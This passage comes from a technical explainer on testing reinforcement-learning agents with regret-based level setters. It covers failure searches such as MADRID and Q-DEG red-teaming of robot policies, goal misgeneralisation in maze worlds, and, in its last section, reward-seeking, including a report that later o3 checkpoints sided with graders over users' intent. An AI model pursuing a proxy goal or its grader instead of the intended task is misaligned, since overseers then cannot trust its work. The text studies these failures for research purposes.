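The minimax regret guarantee covers only levels that the setter could choose. The held-out terrain went beyond the training range, with upward stairs as high as 8 cm (5 cm in training) and trenches up to 20 cm wide (gaps of at most 6 cm in training). Success there is some evidence that skills carry beyond that range, but we can't infer from it how the robots would cope with soft ground or a damaged leg, which the terrain parameters cannot represent.

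A learner may also have weaknesses that its own setter never found, even within the level space. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) describes how players in team games overfit both to the situations they meet in training and to the opponents they face. A learner could similarly overfit to one setter's habits and fail on levels that another setter would choose.

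One way to check is to freeze the learner and train a new setter against it from scratch, with the same limits. If the new setter finds much higher regret than the old one did, the original game had not reached equilibrium and its guarantee does not apply. If it doesn't, how much this shows depends on how thoroughly the new setter searched, because it can stop exploring just as the old one can.

Random testing has a similar limit. If a learner tries each of 10,000 random levels once and succeeds every time, its failure rate on such levels is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. But a level that the generator produces once in a million draws would probably not be in the sample. Finding it requires searching specifically for failures.

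### Searching a trained policy for failures

Samvelyan and colleagues built such a search, called MADRID, and applied it to TiZero, an agent that had trained for 45 days to play simulated 11-a-side football. A level sets the starting positions of the ball and 20 players, leaving out the goalkeepers. The search compares TiZero with 51 reference policies, which are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in bots. It works as follows:

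1. The program divides the pitch into 160 areas and keeps the best level found so far for each combination of ball position and reference policy.
2. It picks a stored level and randomly shifts the players and the ball.
3. The reference policy plays against TiZero from that position, and TiZero also plays against a copy of itself.
4. A goal is worth 1 to the side that scores and −1 to the side that concedes. The estimated regret is the reference policy's result minus TiZero's result against its copy, averaged over four repetitions.
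5. If the estimate is higher than the one stored for that combination, the new level replaces the old one.

Suppose the reference policy scores in all four of its games, while TiZero scores in one of its four and the other three have no goals. The estimated regret is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The reference policy did better from the same position, so the level is probably solvable, and the replay shows what TiZero could have done instead. Dividing the pitch into areas prevents the search from returning many versions of one mistake.

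MADRID found positions from which weaker policies did better than TiZero. TiZero was sometimes ineffective near the opponent's goal, handled the offside rule badly and scored own goals. An average result over full matches would not have revealed these weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, which describes the same experiments, concludes that a policy can have hidden weaknesses even if it seems unbeatable.

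The search has its own selection error. It keeps the highest of many estimates, each based on only four repetitions, so the estimates it keeps tend to be too high. Testers should replay the stored levels before counting them as failures.

Tests should also remove duplicate failures. *DreamTest* (2026) uses learned models of a simulator to predict which scenarios will make a trained agent fail, then checks a limited number of them in the simulator. With 50 checks per run, its best versions found 29% more new failures than the strongest competing method on a parking task, 22% more on a simulated humanoid and 79% more on a driving task. But when the driving search used a genetic algorithm, an average run found 36.8 failures, of which 33.0 were exact repeats and the 3.8 new ones covered about one type of behaviour. When the search used the same models to rank candidate scenarios instead, it found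 12.2 new failures across nearly five types.

A more recent method, Q-DEG, uses the failures to improve the policy. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use it to test robot policies that act on written instructions and camera images. Q-DEG searches over 25 parameters, including the positions of objects, the camera angle and the lighting. If a change makes the scene contradict the instruction, for example by moving a bowl away from the plate it should be next to, the program corrects the scene. Q-DEG looks for scenes in which the policy often fails and which produce different activity inside the policy's network at the start of an attempt.

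The policy attempts each scene four times. Q-DEG gives no credit for scenes where every attempt fails. When some attempts at a scene fail and others succeed, it saves the shortest success, then trains the policy to imitate the saved successes. To reduce forgetting, it adds 10% of the policy's original training data for the standard tasks. Across three policies, this training made the robots more robust to difficult new scenes than training on successes from random scenes or from a search without the reward for variety. It also helped with transfer from simulation to a real robot.

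Requiring at least one success keeps impossible scenes out of the training data, but with only four attempts per scene it also excludes about 66% of the scenes that the policy solves 10% of the time. These scenes need more attempts, or a different policy that can show whether they are solvable.

Once the policy has trained on the scenes that a search found, those scenes no longer count as held-out levels. A fair test of the retrained policy requires a new search, preferably with a different method, because retraining may have fixed only the kinds of failure that the first search was good at finding.

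## Testing whether the learner pursues the intended goal

A learner can handle unfamiliar levels competently and still pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a simulated mouse earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze, and in nearly all of its training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to find the cheese, or it may learn to go to the corner. Both earn almost the same reward in training. If a new maze has the cheese somewhere else, a mouse that learned to go to the corner will navigate skilfully there instead of to the cheese.

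Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The policy keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a proxy goal instead of the one its designers intended. Two groups, led by Lauro Langosco and Rohin Shah, demonstrated it in several environments in 2022. If the mouse had lost its skills, it would get lost or bump into walls. Making it better at unfamiliar mazes would only help it reach the corner more reliably, and a test on held-out mazes would miss the problem if the cheese was in the corner there too.

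### Levels that tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analyse the problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They classify levels by whether pursuing the proxy goal costs anything under the true goal:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return for the true goal.

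A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing. One exception is a maze where walls seal off the cheese, because every policy earns zero reward there.

The word "some" in the second definition matters when walls seal off the corner instead. No policy can then achieve the proxy goal, so every policy counts as optimal for it, including one that goes straight to the cheese. The maze is distinguishing, but whether it penalises a particular corner-seeking mouse depends on what that mouse does when it can't reach the corner.

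### Why a good average is not enough

Ordinary training optimises the average return over a fixed distribution of levels, but in practice it stops somewhat short of the maximum. Let ε be the shortfall that training tolerates, and suppose returns run from 0 to 1. The first theorem is that if the share of distinguishing levels in training is at most ε, some policy is within ε of the best average return in training but pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment.

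Suppose 1% of mazes are distinguishing in training and 95% are after deployment, and the tolerance is 2%. Suppose also that reaching the cheese earns 1 in every maze, and that a corner-seeking mouse earns 0 whenever the cheese is not in the corner.

| Policy | Average return in training | Largest regret on any maze | Average return after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | 1 | 0 | 1 |
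| Goes to the corner | 0.99 | 1 | 0.05 |

The corner-seeking policy's average is 0.01 below the best, which is within the tolerance of 0.02, so training could end with either policy. But the corner-seeking policy's largest regret is the maximum possible, so a setter rewarded for regret would choose mazes with the cheese away from the corner until the learner changed its behaviour.

The second theorem covers policies whose largest regret is within ε of the lowest possible. It assumes that the learner can see the whole level, so one policy can be optimal on every level and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Then

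average regret after deployment ≤ largest regret on any level ≤ ε.

In the example, a policy that meets this condition loses at most 0.02 after deployment, whether distinguishing mazes make up 1% or 100% of the total.

Some risk remains even if the share of distinguishing levels exceeds the tolerance. If 5% of the training mazes were distinguishing, a mouse that always went to the corner would fall 0.05 short of the best average, which is more than the tolerance. But a mouse that ignored the cheese in 40% of the distinguishing mazes would fall 0.02 short, which is within the tolerance. If it were then deployed only in distinguishing mazes, it would fail 40% of the time.

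Using the same ε for both kinds of training makes the comparison look more even than it is, because an average shortfall of 0.02 is much easier to achieve than a shortfall of at most 0.02 on every level, including levels that a generator almost never produces. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse of their second theorem: any policy within ε of the best return for every possible distribution of levels must be a near-minimal-regret policy. Near-minimal regret is therefore equivalent to near-best return on every distribution, and the hard part is getting training to find such a policy. The first theorem shows that average return permits the wrong goal, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce it.

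Minimax training doesn't offer the same protection. If the setter can seal off the cheese, the corner-seeking mouse looks no worse than the other.

### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three grid worlds where the mouse sees the whole maze:

- In the first, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner.
- In the second, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish.
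- In the third, the mouse collects keys and spends them to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that has learned to value keys for themselves wastes time collecting more than it needs.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10% and tested the learners only on distinguishing levels. Some of these levels were unsolvable, so the researchers used learners trained only on distinguishing levels to estimate the highest score to expect.

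The experiments compared random levels with levels chosen by robust replay, which stores and repeats high-regret levels, and by ACCEL, which also edits them. Robust replay and ACCEL each had two versions. One estimated regret as the highest return ever achieved on the level minus the learner's current average return. The other replaced the highest achieved return with the best possible return, which a program found by solving the level.

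With random levels, learners in the first and third worlds pursued the wrong goal unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of training. In the dish world, 1% was enough to prevent this. The learners that pursued the wrong goal still earned high returns on ordinary levels and scored well on the proxy goal on distinguishing levels, so they had kept their skills. Training for much longer made random levels only slightly more reliable in the dish world. Langosco's group had earlier found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, a platform game, so the share needed depends on the environment.

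Regret-based setters usually needed fewer distinguishing levels than random selection did. In the corner world, all four versions prevented the wrong goal with a 1% share of distinguishing levels, while random selection did not. Some versions also prevented it at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was the most reliable, preventing the wrong goal in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. Replay with estimated regret was generally the least reliable.

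The researchers also found that the setters chose distinguishing levels more often than the random generator produced them, except when the setters used estimated regret in the third world. This supports the theorem's explanation, because the improvement came with more practice on the levels that expose the wrong goal.

The change was gradual. In one test, the researchers kept the walls and the mouse's starting position fixed and moved the cheese to 122 different squares. The learner could find the cheese in more of these positions as the share of distinguishing levels rose or the setter became more advanced. This test used only one training run for each method, but it suggests that testers should try many positions before concluding that a learner has the right goal.

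### When estimated regret made things worse

In the keys-and-chests world, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than training on random levels. It estimates regret using the highest return the learner has achieved on a level, and a learner that collects too many keys rarely achieves a high return by chance when there are only three chests.

Suppose opening a chest earns a reward of 1, with no discounting. On a distinguishing level, the learner always opens only one of the three chests, so its true regret is 2. Its estimated regret is 0 because it has never opened more than one. On an ordinary level with three keys, it opens two chests on average and has once opened three, so its true and estimated regret are both 1. The setter therefore keeps the ordinary level and discards the one that would have corrected the learner. ACCEL can then fill its store with edited versions of ordinary levels,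 which may be why it did worse here than replay with the same estimate.

Other scores could have the same problem. If a mouse always goes to the corner, mazes with the cheese elsewhere score zero on both learnability and Maximised Negative Advantage, because the mouse never solves them. Either score could still work if the mouse sometimes reaches the cheese by accident, particularly early in training before its behaviour is fixed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test learnability, but they suggest it might help if it leads to more practice on distinguishing levels.

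One proposal is to train a separate policy to estimate the best possible return, as PAIRED does. But that policy could acquire the same proxy goal as the learner, since it trains on the same levels. If both agents go to the corner, their returns are equal and the estimated regret is zero. A program that solves the maze avoids this problem because it computes the regret exactly. The results with exact regret are therefore the best evidence for the theory, but they are a poor guide to what a setter can achieve in environments that no program can solve.

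### What the guarantee takes for granted

An advantage over hand-designed tests is that nobody has to know the proxy goal in advance or label the distinguishing levels. But the setter must be able to find such levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so the setter relied on the random generator for the first examples. When edits could create distinguishing levels, ACCEL could prevent the learner from pursuing the wrong goal even if the generator never produced any such levels.

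If the simulator cannot represent a level that distinguishes the intended goal from another goal, no choice of levels will help. For example, if every maze in the simulator has the cheese on a dish, the learner's regret is zero whether it pursues the cheese or the dish. One alternative is a learner that recognises unfamiliar situations and asks an expert what to do, with some penalty for asking.

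The reward must also be correct on the distinguishing levels. This is a strong assumption, because these levels are often rare and unusual, so designers are less likely to have checked the reward there. A regret-based setter can make a reward error more harmful. Suppose that a bug in one maze out of 100,000 gives a reward of 5 for bumping into a certain wall, while the cheese gives the usual 1. Random training would almost never include that maze. But a mouse that goes to the cheese there has a regret of 4, higher than on any correct maze, so a regret-based setter would choose the maze repeatedly until the mouse learned to bump into the wall.

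Hidden information also weakens the guarantee. If the level space includes the two unmarked doors, the theorem for partly observed levels adds their irreducible regret of 0.5 to the tolerance. The limit on regret after deployment to mazes then rises from 0.02 to 0.52, which would permit a mouse that ignored the cheese half the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest addressing this with Beukman and colleagues' stricter version of minimax regret.

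### Recording what the learner chooses

A pass/fail test cannot distinguish a learner that fails to find the goal from one that pursues something else. To tell them apart, testers can list the features that accompanied the goal in training, such as its position, colour or shape. They can then build levels where each feature appears without the others and record what the learner reaches.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a large test of this kind without a setter. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in an 8 × 8 maze. Twelve agents had a single goal, and the other 96 trained on a second goal after the first. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 possible pairs from a set that included a new colour and two new shapes. They ran 100 episodes per pair and recorded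 which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))).

If A's score is 1 higher than the other object's, for example, the agent chooses A about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 90% of the remaining pairs. Training had never required the agents to choose between objects, so their choices could easily have been erratic.

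Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. Goals from the first stage of training still affected behaviour after the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new feature. An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross would tend to value redness more, and the cross shape less, than if its first goal had shared nothing with the second. Reversing the order of training could change the result considerably.

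Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences from the training history alone. Their model represents an agent as a few numbers and adjusts them in simulated training so that the agent is more likely to reach each stage's goal. The model also worked for kinds of training history it had not been fitted to.

These results matter for setters because a setter controls the order of training. If its first levels all have the cheese in the corner, the learner could develop a preference for the corner and keep it after the setter finds better levels. The experiments did not test this directly, and their agents switched abruptly between two fixed goals, whereas a setter usually changes the levels gradually. But the results are a reason to check for proxy goals learned early in the curriculum as well as those learned at the end.

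### Varied training and reward-seeking

Varying the levels works against proxy goals like the corner, which earn reward only in some environments, but it may favour strategies that earn reward in all of them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for how training makes some traits of a model more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. A reward-seeking model aims at whatever its grader rewards rather than at the task itself. When the same compute covers more environments, a habit that is useful in only one of them gets less practice, while reward-seeking can earn reward in every one.

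*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that the rarer reward-seeking is before training, the more varied the training must be for it to dominate. The boundary between where reward-seeking dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of the two quantities.

Neither study examined regret-based setters. A setter might increase variety by searching for unusual levels or reduce it by replaying a few high-regret ones, so the prediction doesn't apply to setters straightforwardly. But minimax regret offers no obvious protection against reward-seeking. If the reward is correct on every training level, a learner that seeks reward behaves just like one that seeks the cheese, and its regret is zero. The two goals lead to different behaviour only where the reward is wrong or the learner can tamper with it. On those levels, the reward-seeker would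 have lower regret if regret were calculated from the faulty reward.

The evidence from language models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in reinforcement learning sided more with their grader when they had learned that its criteria differed from what users or developers wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so the failed replication does not refute the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't always make a model more inclined to seek reward.
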